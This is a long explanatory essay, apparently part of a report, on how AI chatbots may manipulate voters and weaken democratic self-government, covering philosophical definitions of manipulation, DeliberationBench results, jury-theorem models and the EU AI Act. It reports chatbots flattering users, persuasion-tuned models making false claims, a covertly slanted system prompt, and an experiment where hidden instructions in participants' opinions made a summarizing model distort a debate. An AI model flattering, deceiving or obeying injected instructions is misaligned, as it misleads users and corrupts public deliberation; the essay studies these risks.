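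$$|p'-q| > |p-q|$$

Suppose the voter thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the charge would reduce traffic, and would say 60 per cent if she had studied all the evidence. An answer is deceptive if it lowers her estimate or raises it above 70 per cent, because either change leaves her further from 60 than she started.

Tarsney chose the user's own informed view as the standard, rather than the truth, to avoid paternalism. A standard based on what the evidence supports might allow a model to hide the side effects of vaccines so that users reached the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. A weakness of Tarsney's standard is that somebody has to choose the order and wording of "all the relevant information", and the framing experiments described earlier suggest that these choices can affect what a reader concludes.

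*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's control over their own thinking or the quality of their decisions. Susser co-wrote the paper, but its definition of a manipulative output doesn't mention secrecy or intention.

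El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the division is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame a client about her body in the same conversation. They also point out that rational persuasion can do harm when people lack important information. For example, a sound argument for giving a child a nutritious meal can lead to harm if the child is allergic to it.

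### Four answers about a congestion charge

The differences between these accounts matter most in ordinary cases. Suppose a city is about to vote on the charge, and residents ask chatbots about it.

A newspaper that supports a charge on driving has told its chatbot to emphasise cleaner air and faster buses. The chatbot's answer is accurate but leaves out the cost to people who drive to early shifts. A campaign has told its chatbot to persuade people with plenty of facts, and the chatbot produces 25 claims in a few minutes. Several are false, although nobody asked it to lie. A third chatbot, trained on users' ratings, tells a cyclist who complains about drivers that she has seen through arguments that fool most people. A fourth runs on a system prompt that users can't read.

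The table applies the four definitions to these cases. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, since none of the philosophers discussed these examples.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty belief, emotion or attention | Away from her informed view | Exploited bias or misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but one-sided | Probably, if users can't easily tell | Yes, if meant to distort attention | Depends on where it moves her | Unclear |
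| Dense, with false claims | Only if somebody meant to deceive | Only if somebody meant to mislead | Usually | Yes |
| Flattering | Only if deliberate and unnoticed | Only if deliberate | Yes, if it makes her too certain | Yes |
| Undisclosed system prompt | Yes, if somebody wrote it to slant answers covertly | Depends on the answers | Depends on the answers | Depends on the answers |

The one-sided answer is the hardest to classify. It looks like rational persuasion because it consists of relevant facts, but Noggle's point about attention explains how it could still mislead. A reader may believe nothing false about the charge and still give too little thought to shift workers. The classification depends largely on what she takes the answer to be. If she asked for the case in favour, she knows there is another side and can look for it. But if she asked whether the charge was a good idea and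 took the reply as an overview, the newspaper has used her trust to hide the drawbacks from her.

The accounts disagree about the campaign's answer because nobody intended the falsehoods. Persuasion training and prompts that ask for many facts can make a model less accurate even if nobody wants that. Klenk's account fits this case better. It defines manipulation as influence that is meant to be effective but whose methods are not chosen in order to show the person reasons. Someone who runs automated tests on a website and keeps whichever design sells most may be manipulating customers without intending to trick them.

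In 2024 Klenk described fine-tuning chatbots for effective influence as a future possibility. The reward model in the *Science* experiments, which selected replies for persuasiveness alone, came close to this. Selecting replies this way is manipulation on Klenk's account, even if the reward model happens to choose only sound arguments because those work best. The account is therefore more useful for identifying careless ways of building a chatbot than for determining which conversations harmed someone.

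Flattery gives the cyclist no new reason to support the charge, but it may make her more certain and less curious about the other side. She might recognise the flattery and enjoy it anyway, so an account based on secrecy may not cover it. It can also happen without anyone at the company planning it. The effect on her thinking matters more for her autonomy than whether anyone is to blame. Tarsney's standard and that of El-Sayed and colleagues both cover the case because neither requires anyone to be at fault.

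A system prompt can be secret without being manipulative. Most of it may deal with tone, formatting or the date, and few users would reconsider their views on a tax after reading it. An instruction is more suspect if it works only while users don't know about it. In February 2025, for example, Grok's system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Somebody wrote it deliberately, and users who trusted Grok's account of the evidence couldn't easily tell that some was missing. Once they knew, they could allow for the omission.

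The third premise is only that post-optimisation makes such steering possible. The changes to Grok's prompt and the models that researchers trained to be partisan are enough to show this. Nobody has determined how often providers and deployers do it or how many users it affects.

### Being manipulated and still autonomous

Showing that someone was manipulated may not prove that they lost autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, accuse Susser and colleagues of equating manipulation with loss of autonomy. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that helps users escape social convention by reminding them of their goals and prompting them to reconsider their motives. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends and takes up triathlon training, and she endorses both decisions on reflection. Klenk and Hancock say she is autonomous by the usual definitions, yet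 the app seems to have manipulated her.

The example is not very convincing because Cordula chose the app for this purpose and it keeps prompting her to examine her reasons. Anyone who thinks she is autonomous may therefore doubt that the app manipulated her. Klenk and Hancock's general argument is stronger. If a person endorses a belief on reflection, critics can ask where the standards she used to judge it came from, then where those came from, and so on without end. Manipulation could have entered at any point, and a theory that required a history entirely free of it would leave nobody autonomous.

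They conclude that researchers need evidence that a technology reduces autonomy and can't infer this from the definition of manipulation. This weakens the second premise, which should say that hidden steering often corrupts reflection, not that it must. The persuasion experiments don't show how often this happens, because they measure how far opinions move and seldom test whether people would stand by the change after learning what caused it.

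### Outside causes, good reasons and free choice

A broader version of the same worry is that every political belief has outside causes. Parents, teachers, newspapers and neighbours all influence what people think, and people don't think a voter lacks autonomy just because her mother was a trade unionist. Susser and colleagues reply that people can usually recognise such influences and take account of them. The voter can ask herself whether her mother's trade unionism explains her view of strikes, but she can't do the same with a system prompt she has never seen.

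This reply works only in part, since people are also unaware of many ordinary influences. A reader may not know why a newspaper put one story on its front page and another on page twelve. The chatbot's influence differs from the newspaper's in degree, depending on how easily a reader can discover the influence and compare it with others, and on whether somebody chose it for its effect on her. El-Sayed and colleagues give three reasons to expect generative AI to be worse in these respects. It can adjust its approach during a conversation, it can persuade in small steps over a long period, and it holds far too many conversations for people to review.

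A more serious objection is that chatbots persuade mostly with facts and arguments, which people have to think about. In the experiments, models that made more claims were generally more persuasive. A voter who changes her mind because she has learned that a similar charge halved traffic elsewhere has used her reason. Anyone who objects to all AI persuasion would also have to object to teachers and encyclopedias.

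But an influence can work through a person's reasoning and still fail to respect it. The philosopher Massimo Renzo, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons and use it for their own ends. A careful reader who is given ten true facts on one side and none on the other may reason well and still reach a conclusion that somebody else chose for her. False claims make this worse, and participants in the experiments were very poor at noticing them. Speed also matters, because few people can check 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation. Still, if the claims are true, relevant and fairly chosen, there is little to object to, even when a company hoped to persuade.

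Users can also choose their chatbots and leave them, which is a good defence of openly partisan products. Someone who picks a conservative chatbot because she wants conservative answers exercises her autonomy, just as she would by subscribing to a conservative magazine. But people who choose a chatbot for meal planning or spreadsheets haven't agreed to an undisclosed view on immigration. Their choice also doesn't protect them from later changes, since a company can edit the prompt overnight. Tarsney compares reliance on chatbots to reliance on navigation apps, which drivers trust so much that an app could easily route them past particular billboards.

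Finally, no assistant can be free of values. Every answer has to put something first and leave something out, and even a policy of giving both sides equal space requires deciding which questions have two sides. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a related point about "nudges", which change how people see their options without removing any. He considers it pointless to object to nudging as such, because a cafeteria, for example, has to put some food at eye level.

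Every answer a language model gives has some emphasis, but that doesn't excuse a company that picks the emphasis to move votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general point with two people travelling to interviews for the same job. Their train is so crowded that passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, and one candidate takes advantage of this to bump his rival out of the door just before it closes. He is still to blame, even though some bumping was inevitable.

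Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, also questions how inevitable nudges are. Researchers struggle to find rewordings of a choice that reliably change what people pick, so for many choices, a large number of wordings must make little difference. A developer who can't avoid framing an answer could still use one of these. That is easier for a short question about a pension plan than for a long answer about immigration, where the selection of facts is part of the content.

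The replies narrow the original argument to cases where someone steers a model's political answers, or carelessly lets training do so, and users could not easily discover this but would discount the answers if they did. The argument no longer covers every model with a political leaning, every persuasive conversation or every unpublished prompt. Hidden steering of this kind can be wrong without being the worst thing a chatbot could do, and some philosophers would allow it to prevent great harm. Whoever does the steering must show that telling users would not have worked.

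### When a chatbot replaces the user's judgement

People could also lose autonomy by using a chatbot that nobody has slanted, if they stop forming judgements for themselves. LSE's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a framework by Chris Anderson and Elena Pro, published in *Perspectives on Politics*, for telling when AI supports citizens' judgement and when it replaces it. Anderson and Pro begin with a long-standing finding that citizens struggle with political information, rely on mental shortcuts and face barriers to taking part. AI tools can help by explaining a policy or helping someone put her views into words, but they also interpret the information and affect which views get attention.

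The framework separates forming a political judgement from acting on it. AI can make it easier to take part in politics while making people's judgements less independent, or help people reflect on what they want while limiting their ability to act on it effectively. Anderson and Pro call this tension the autonomy paradox. They argue that the same system can have different results depending on the political task and how a citizen uses it.

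A resident who has already decided to oppose a congestion charge might ask a chatbot to turn her notes into a letter to the council. The judgement is hers, and the chatbot helps her act on it. Another resident with no opinion might ask for a letter against the charge and send whatever comes back. He has taken part in politics, but the letter may not reflect any judgement of his own. A third might ask the chatbot to question her assumptions and end up with a better-informed view, but the council might then overlook her letter among thousands that took other people a minute each to generate.

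LSE's summary describes the deeper problem as the erosion of people's capacity to know whether a political opinion is their own. This goes beyond the numbered argument, which requires a hidden party with an aim. It also means that disclosing every prompt and removing every slant would not be enough to protect autonomy. Anderson and Pro offer a framework and a research agenda, but they do not measure how many people have lost this capacity. Citizens relied on party leaders and favourite columnists long before chatbots, so researchers would need to show that relying on AI is worse.

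Refusing to use AI is not an obvious solution either. Koralus describes a dilemma in which people either lose autonomy to systems that frame their choices or lose agency, the ability to act effectively, because they face too many complicated decisions without help. A voter with twenty local measures on the ballot and one free evening may govern herself better with a chatbot's help. Koralus proposes designing AI that, like Socrates, asks users questions and lets them reach their own conclusions.

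### Comparing chatbots with public deliberation

To tell good influence from bad, researchers need an example of good influence for comparison. *DeliberationBench* uses deliberative polls for this, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree. They then repeat the survey. The change in opinion gives an idea of what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider the issues properly.

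The researchers took results from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, which covered 65 proposals on 12 topics. Half the topics concerned how chatbots should behave, and the others included taxes, benefits, voting and energy. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each a topic and one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the model, and a control group talked with it about travel. The models had instructions to act as discussion partners, not to persuade. Conversations on the assigned topics lasted about ten minutes on average.

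About 44 per cent of the people who discussed a topic said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on American politics and 1.30 on chatbot policy. These averages count shifts in either direction and include the ordinary variation in how people answer the same question twice, so they are not comparable with the persuasion effects in earlier experiments.

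The main result was favourable to the models. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after conversations with chatbots, and this link was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such link, which suggests that discussing the topic caused the match. However, the control group was only a third as large, so a weak link would have been harder to detect. The six models had very similar effects on opinion.

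Chatbots did not reproduce the reduction in polarisation that people seem to get from talking to each other. In the deliberative polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points, but after the chatbot conversations it was essentially unchanged. The overall spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 points after those conversations, although this was not clearly different from the control group. As a possible explanation, the researchers suggest that chatbots may agree with users more than political opponents would, but they did not test this.

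The researchers argue that deliberative polling plausibly preserves autonomy, because participants change their minds mainly by recognising reasons they endorse. They treat a similar pattern of opinion change as initial evidence that a chatbot's influence is acceptable too. But the benchmark compares only the resulting changes in opinion, not how the chatbot produced them. If deliberation increased support for nuclear power, a model that invented statistics in its favour could score well, while a model that gave users an excellent new argument against it could score badly. The researchers acknowledge that similar shifts can have different causes and that a chatbot might sometimes do better than a poll, and they advise against training models to match the benchmark.

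Another limitation is that the benchmark relies on averages, while autonomy belongs to individuals. An average shift could match a deliberative poll even if many of the people who changed their views would have rejected the change after seeing all the evidence. The benchmark is more useful for monitoring whole products. If an update to a chatbot suddenly moved opinion on taxes in the opposite direction from the polls, investigators would have good reason to look at what the company had changed. The benchmark would not help with immigration, which the researchers left out because the relevant facts had changed too much since the last poll.

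Researchers could test autonomy more directly by measuring people's views before and after a conversation, then showing them the system prompt and the strongest evidence on both sides, and giving them time to decide whether they still accept the change. Tarsney proposes a similar comparison, but without showing people the prompt, and estimates that evaluating a single model would take at least thousands of hours of work.

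## The threat to collective self-government

Checking whether each user still accepts her new opinion could miss harm to the public as a whole. A resident who uses a chatbot to polish her letter about a congestion charge harms nobody, but if ten thousand residents do the same, the council can no longer treat a well-argued letter as a rough sign that its writer has thought hard about the plan. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues describe this problem in public consultations and stress that every submission may be honest and within the rules.

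Small effects also add up in elections. Lazar points out in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that someone who can shift each person's politics by a fraction of a per cent has very little power over any one of them, but may have a great deal over an evenly divided electorate. The electorate as a whole therefore has a much stronger complaint than any single voter.

Critics give three main reasons to expect this kind of harm. People who rely on the same models may make the same mistakes, a few companies may hold unchecked power over public debate, and citizens may lose skills they need to govern themselves.

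### When voters share a source of error

A majority can be much more reliable than the people in it. The French mathematician Condorcet showed this in 1785 for questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. If an odd number of voters, $n$, each have the same chance $p$ of choosing the correct answer, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

$$M(p)=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

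If $p$ is above one half, this probability rises towards one as the number of voters grows. If 1,001 voters are each right 55 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 99.9 per cent of the time, because more than half of them are very unlikely to be wrong on the same question.

Now suppose that each voter has a chance $c$ of copying the answer of one language model and otherwise decides alone. If the model is right with probability $m$, the majority is right with probability

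$$P = m\,M\big(p(1-c)+c\big)+(1-m)\,M\big(p(1-c)\big)$$

The two terms cover the cases where the model is right and where it is wrong. If 5 per cent of voters copy a wrong answer from the model, each voter's chance of being right drops from 55 to about 52 per cent, and the majority is still right about nine times in ten. If 20 per cent copy it, each voter's chance drops to 44 per cent, and the majority is almost always wrong. The table shows how often the majority of 1,001 voters is right across both cases.

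| Share of voters who copy | Model right 55% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 97% | 99% |
| 10% | 72% | 94% |
| 20% | 55% | 90% |

*Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) shows that a large electorate can withstand copying only if the share of voters who copy the model stays below $\Delta/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the other voters' chances of choosing the right and the wrong answer. With a gap of 10 points, the limit is about 9 per cent. Above the limit, the majority is right only as often as the model, and adding more voters doesn't help. The paper also shows that when the model and the voters are equally accurate, the correlation between any two votes is $c^2$, where $c$ is the share who copy. Copying by 20 per cent of voters therefore produces a correlation of only 0.04, which would be easy to overlook in a survey.

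Only a small minority of American voters used a chatbot for election information in 2026, so few can have copied its answers outright. But a model can damage a majority's judgment even when voters don't copy it. If every voter consulted the same model, and a wrong answer lowered each voter's chance of being right from 55 to 50 per cent, the majority would be right only half the time when the model was wrong.

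The example makes the strong assumptions that all voters are equally competent and vote for the answer they think correct, that those who don't copy the model judge independently of it and of each other, and that the model gives everyone the same answer. Real voters aren't independent even without a shared model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but voters still share evidence, concepts and assumptions, which tend to push their errors in the same direction. It calls the idea that huge electorates are infallible untenable. No real electorate starts out 99.9 per cent reliable, so the calculation exaggerates how much reliability a shared model could destroy.

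The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a congestion charge would speed up the buses. There may be no correct answer to whether faster buses would justify the cost to shift workers.

A more accurate model does less damage, but in the last row of the table, a model far more accurate than any single voter still makes the majority less reliable than it would have been alone. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) similarly argues that the theorem can fail when a human opinion leader's views are reliable, so that "good leaders may be bad" for democracy. However, Estlund's *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (1994) showed that opinion leaders can improve a majority's reliability under certain conditions. The effect of a shared model depends on how well people would have judged without it. If voters are right only 51 per cent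 of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters reaches the correct answer about 74 per cent of the time on its own, and 90 per cent if a fifth of them copy the more accurate model.

Careful voters might ask several models and trust them when they agree. If five models are each right 70 per cent of the time and make unrelated errors, a unanimous answer is right almost 99 per cent of the time. But if all five make the same errors, their shared answer is right only 70 per cent of the time, and it looks the same to the user. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) warn of this in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* and cite experiments in which people often treated related evidence as independent.

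### Fewer ways to frame a question

In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) apply Condorcet's independence condition to chatbots. They accept that news coverage already made voters' errors similar, but argue that AI's influence is more pervasive and that users' beliefs might eventually converge on a model's bias.

In their longer draft from a month later, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues make a more cautious claim that is easier to defend. They worry about "belief homogenization", in which people who depend on a few similar models draw on a smaller stock of arguments and ways of defining a problem. They no longer suggest that AI will convert a population to one ideology. Training contributes to homogenization by suppressing answers that score badly, as in the earlier rent-control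 example.

A council officer, a reporter and a campaigner might all ask similar models to summarise a dispute over a congestion charge. The summaries might all cover traffic, air quality and the cost to drivers. If none mentions who will hold the records of every car's movements, that question may not come up at a public meeting, even if each summary is accurate and balanced.

There is evidence for only part of this account. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research showing that models could imitate many styles but expressed a narrower range of ideas than people did, and that people who used the same model produced more similar text. The claim that public debate as a whole has narrowed is still an inference. Market pressure could also counter such narrowing, because companies that want models to make scientific discoveries need them to produce unusual ideas. According to the two drafts,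 however, this pressure is weak in government communications, legal work and everyday conversation, where users often prefer a safe, predictable answer.

Personalisation could have the opposite effect and harden the differences between people. Sycophantic answers can make each person's own errors harder to correct, even if they don't push everyone into the same error. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think that both could happen at once, with people using the same stock phrases to defend beliefs that are moving further apart. They set three conditions for a serious social problem: chatbots must displace sources that used to expose people to disagreement, memory and personalisation must become common, and companies must gain more from keeping users than from correcting them.

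They also cite a study of 900 people in which personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, although the much larger *Science* experiments found only a small gain. Neither result settles whether models harden users' political beliefs, because that would happen over months of a model agreeing with a user, and these experiments tested short attempts to change someone's mind.

### Power that nobody has used

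The argument so far has depended on what models say, but the argument from domination applies even to a model that has never given a slanted answer. It comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the US Republican Party), which holds that people are free only if nobody has unaccountable power over them.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices the other is in a position to make. The standard example is a slave whose kind master never gives an order. The slave is still not free, because the master could start giving orders at any moment and the slave has to live with that in mind.

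*Grok, Is This True?* (Kreuder, 2025) applies the idea to chatbots by comparing their users to a student whose rich but vengeful uncle pays for medical school. Even if the uncle never withdraws the money, the student's future depends on his moods. Kreuder argues that people who rely on a chatbot to check facts similarly depend on the preferences of its owners, who could change its instructions at any time. A provider could give fair answers about every party for ten years and still hold this power. Maas, in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, also treats the uncontrolled power of digital technologies as a problem of domination.

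The changes to Grok's prompt leave little doubt that providers can interfere. It is less clear that they can do so with impunity, because users can leave, employees can talk to journalists, and a scandal can cost a company business. Pettit's definition allows for degrees, so the argument is strongest where users couldn't detect a change, have no good alternative and can't challenge the company.

The definition also excludes unintended interference. According to Hamilton, interference is unjust only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices, so someone who unknowingly takes your favourite seat on a train doesn't dominate you. A company therefore doesn't dominate users merely because its model picked up a political leaning by accident, but it may still dominate them by having the power to remove, keep or reverse that leaning as it likes.

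Some philosophers think republicans worry too much about unused power. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, whom both Hamilton and Lazar discuss, defend theories of freedom based on interference and the risk of it. On this view, a company that will almost certainly never tilt its chatbot's answers takes away very little freedom. The comparison with slavery is also weak in one respect, because a slave tries to please his master, while someone who asks a chatbot about pensions doesn't adjust her opinions to please the company that made it.

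Politicians and publishers might defer to the companies that own chatbots, even without being threatened. A senator who expects millions of voters to ask a chatbot about her record has a reason to avoid angering its owner, and so does a newspaper that depends on chatbots to send it readers. This is speculation about incentives, but if it happened, the companies' power over what chatbots say would affect public debate even if they never used it.

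A provider's power also depends on how precisely it can steer its model. Tech Policy Press' *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* argues that technology billionaires' influence on how citizens see the world depends on control over what models can and can't output. Elon Musk's trouble with Grok's prompt suggests that this control was still clumsy in 2025. Better alignment methods would make models safer in many ways, but would also give owners more of this influence.

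Lazar measures power by its degree, scope and concentration. A chatbot's power over any one user's politics is usually low in degree, since most measured shifts are a few points. But that power is wide in scope, because people ask about everything from taxes to school boards, and highly concentrated, because a single decision can affect millions of users.

Such power can be illegitimate even when those who hold it mean well. Lazar argues that it must be used for justified ends, through proper procedures and by people with the authority to use it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, Google and Apple decided how contact-tracing apps could work on their phones. They chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't supplement human contact tracing. Lazar objects that public health authorities should have made that choice, even if the companies struck the right balance. Similarly, a provider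 that sincerely tries to make its model neutral still decides for everyone which questions have two respectable sides. It would have a better claim to legitimacy if it explained those decisions, applied them consistently and let outsiders contest them.

Automation can sometimes reduce domination. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose work Hamilton discusses, argue that algorithms could replace officials' moods and prejudices with consistent rules. They add that citizens must have equal influence over whoever runs the system, or it could simply transmit its creators' will. Hamilton doubts that states can easily give citizens that influence over multinational companies that change their products faster than legislators can respond.

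### Losing political skills

The freedom to stop using a chatbot is worth less to someone who can no longer manage without it. Kreuder expects a vicious circle in which people use chatbots for convenience, get worse at research and critical thinking, and then need chatbots more. Kreuder's main evidence is an MIT study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker neural connectivity and remembered less of what they had written than people who wrote without one.

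Writing an essay is different from judging a politician, and less effort during a task doesn't prove a lasting loss of ability. Kreuder recalls a similar worry in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates feared that writing would ruin people's memories, but accepts that the benefits of books far outweigh that harm. Kreuder also points out that a chatbot's owner can change its answers later, whereas a book stays the same. This makes dependence on a chatbot riskier, but it doesn't show that the dependence is growing.

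If political skills did decline, majority decisions could become less reliable even if the models were unbiased. In Condorcet's example, lowering each voter's chance of being right from 55 to 51 per cent cuts the chance that a majority of 1,001 independent voters is right from 99.9 to about 74 per cent. A model that gives people correct answers could hide the decline. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, worries that people may get truths from models without the reflective understanding that collective reasoning requires. Someone who knows only that a chatbot called the congestion charge effective can't explain why it works, notice when circumstances have changed or answer a neighbour's objection.

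The *BallotBot* experiment described earlier suggests the opposite, but its participants had access to the chatbot. To test for lost skills, researchers would have to follow regular users for months, take the chatbot away, and compare how well they and a control group judge an unfamiliar proposal.

### The comparison with media owners

Private companies steered political opinion long before chatbots. A newspaper's owner appoints the editor, the editor decides what goes on the front page, and readers see none of the instructions. Broadcasters choose which guests to invite. Nobody elects these people, and one owner may control several outlets. Anyone who thinks that AI providers dominate the public should probably say the same of a powerful press owner, which extends the argument to the press but doesn't refute it.

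Chatbots may also influence people in much the same way as older media. In the research that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues review, newspapers and broadcasters seldom converted people directly, but had more influence over which issues people noticed and how they described them. Earlier fears about new media are also a reason for some caution in judging the danger. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that people exaggerated the threat of "filter bubbles", in which algorithms show users only what they already believe, and that online political segregation is modest compared with segregation in face-to-face networks.

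The comparison fails mainly because conversations with chatbots are private. When a newspaper prints something false or slanted, its rivals can quote it and attack it in front of the same public, but a chatbot's answer may have only one reader. Outsiders caught Grok's strange remarks quickly, in part because it made them publicly on X. Personalisation makes slant even harder to detect, because two neighbours who get different answers can't tell whether the company tilted one answer or the model was responding to something they had said.

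People also use chatbots differently from news media. They read or watch the news for part of the day, but they may turn to a chatbot for help with work, shopping and family problems, and then trust its answer about a referendum because it has helped them before. Regular readers usually know which way their newspaper leans, and an editorial can't answer their objections as a chatbot can.

Slanting the news takes more cooperation within a company than slanting a chatbot. An owner who wants a misleading series of articles needs reporters and editors to produce it, and any of them can refuse or tell a competitor. Adding a sentence to a system prompt may take only one employee. However, critics can test a chatbot by asking it the same question thousands of times, which they can't do with an editor. These tests are useful only if the company gives testers the same model and instructions as everyone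 else.

### Competition and open models

Competition among models is a good answer to the fear of shared errors, provided the models make different mistakes. Suppose the 20 per cent of voters who copy a model are split evenly among four models instead of all using one. If each model is right 55 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority of 1,001 voters is right about 81 per cent of the time instead of 55. If the four models always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 55 per cent, even if each model is sold by a different company.

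Leading models differ in how they answer questions. Sasahara and colleagues cite measurements in which pairs of similarly accurate models disagreed on 16 to 38 per cent of multiple-choice questions. But those rates also depend on the number of possible answers and on what the models share in their training, so they don't measure how often the models would mislead voters in the same direction.

Competition also weakens domination by letting users switch to another company. A company that expects to lose customers if it tilts its answers can't act with complete impunity. But customers will leave over a tilt only if they notice it, and a user whose assistant has years of stored conversations may tolerate a lot before switching. Users could also leave a company for being fair, since people tend to prefer chatbots that share their politics.

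Open models go further, because a university, a newspaper or a citizens' group can run one on its own computers and write its own instructions. The original developer can't change that copy. But the copy keeps whatever leaning it acquired in training, and many organisations that build on the same model may inherit the same blind spots. Most people will also use a version that someone else runs, which gives the operator power over them. Open models therefore do more to spread power among institutions than to give it to individual voters.

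### What citizens could gain

Language models could help with some of democracy's problems. An election makes each voter choose between bundles of policies, so a voter who likes one candidate's tax plan and another's housing plan can't vote for both. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies whether personal AI agents could help citizens express more detailed preferences.

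The data came from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers compared pairs of proposals drawn from 67 policies in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero and two co-authors fine-tuned six language models on some of these choices and used them to predict the rest. The models' predictions were more accurate than assuming that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing people always choose Bolsonaro's. Adding the predictions to a random sample of participants also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone.

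The rule was easy to outperform because few people agree with a candidate on everything. The participants were also volunteers. Still, the result suggests that models can detect political preferences that party labels don't capture. A government could use such estimates to find proposals with support across party lines, or an assistant could show a citizen the few measures, out of hundreds, that she would probably care about.

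Models might also ease division by explaining an opponent's position in terms that a user finds sympathetic. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept this possibility but expect companies to favour models that agree with their users unless they deliberately design them otherwise. Evidence that models can ease division is modest so far. Unlike meetings between citizens, the chatbots in *DeliberationBench* didn't narrow the gap between the parties, but they hadn't been instructed to, so a model built for that purpose might do better.

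Citizens can delegate only so much to AI agents. An agent that predicts a voter's preferences relies on what she wanted before, but she might have changed her mind after hearing from people the policy would hurt. If agents voted for millions of people and ran on the same few models, they would also reintroduce shared errors, which violate the assumption of independent votes in Condorcet's theorem. Outsiders could tamper with the agents too. Using data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in Britain, Gudiño-Rosero tested attacks in which participants hide instructions in their written opinions so that a model summarizing the discussion exaggerates one view or omits another. The attacks' success depended on the balance of opinion in the group and the attackers' rhetoric.

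## What the law covers and what it leaves out

Suppose a country is about to hold a referendum on letting cities charge drivers to enter the centre. The company behind a popular chatbot opposes the charge and fine-tunes its model. When people ask about the referendum, the chatbot now starts with the cost to commuters and small shops, and mentions cleaner air only in its last line. Every statement is accurate, and the company tells nobody about the fine-tuning.

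Several European laws come close to covering this case, but none clearly forbids it. In the United States, the Constitution probably protects the company. In China, the outcome would depend mostly on which side the government was on.

### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's main law on AI is the AI Act of 2024, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses. Legislators amended it in July 2026 and postponed part of it. The table lists the rules that might apply to the referendum case, with the maximum fine for a large company as a share of its worldwide annual turnover.

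| Rule | Applies from | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on manipulative techniques | 2 February 2025 | 7% |
| AI Act: duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) | 3% |
| AI Act: duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | 3% |
| AI Act: duties for systems intended to influence votes | 2 December 2027 | 3% |
| Digital Services Act | 17 February 2024 | 6% |
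| Political advertising regulation | 10 October 2025 | 6% |

Most of the AI Act dates are in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Eduverse's copy of the amended text. The postponed date is in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain kinds of manipulation outright. In the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, officials divide the ban into four conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

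1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The company has clearly put an AI system on the market, and the ban applies to general-purpose chatbots as well as specialised ones. It is less clear whether a slanted selection of true facts is a banned technique. The first proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and amendments from the European Parliament led to the wider wording, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Commission's examples include "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to some content so that people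 don't notice other content. Leaving cleaner air to the last line could fairly be called misdirection. The Commission also cites a ruling under consumer law that accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decisions.

The tuning probably counts as a manipulative technique, even if the company says it was only persuading people. Persuasion is legal, but the Commission's account of lawful persuasion requires openness about the system's aims, and this company hid them.

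Material distortion is harder to show. The European Commission requires a substantial effect on people's ability to decide, and normally judges this by the average member of the affected group. An average user who reads a slanted answer can still talk to friends and read the official leaflet, and will probably vote as she would have anyway. The ban covers aims as well as effects, and the company did want to change votes, but its lawyers could argue that it aimed to nudge people, not to impair their judgement.

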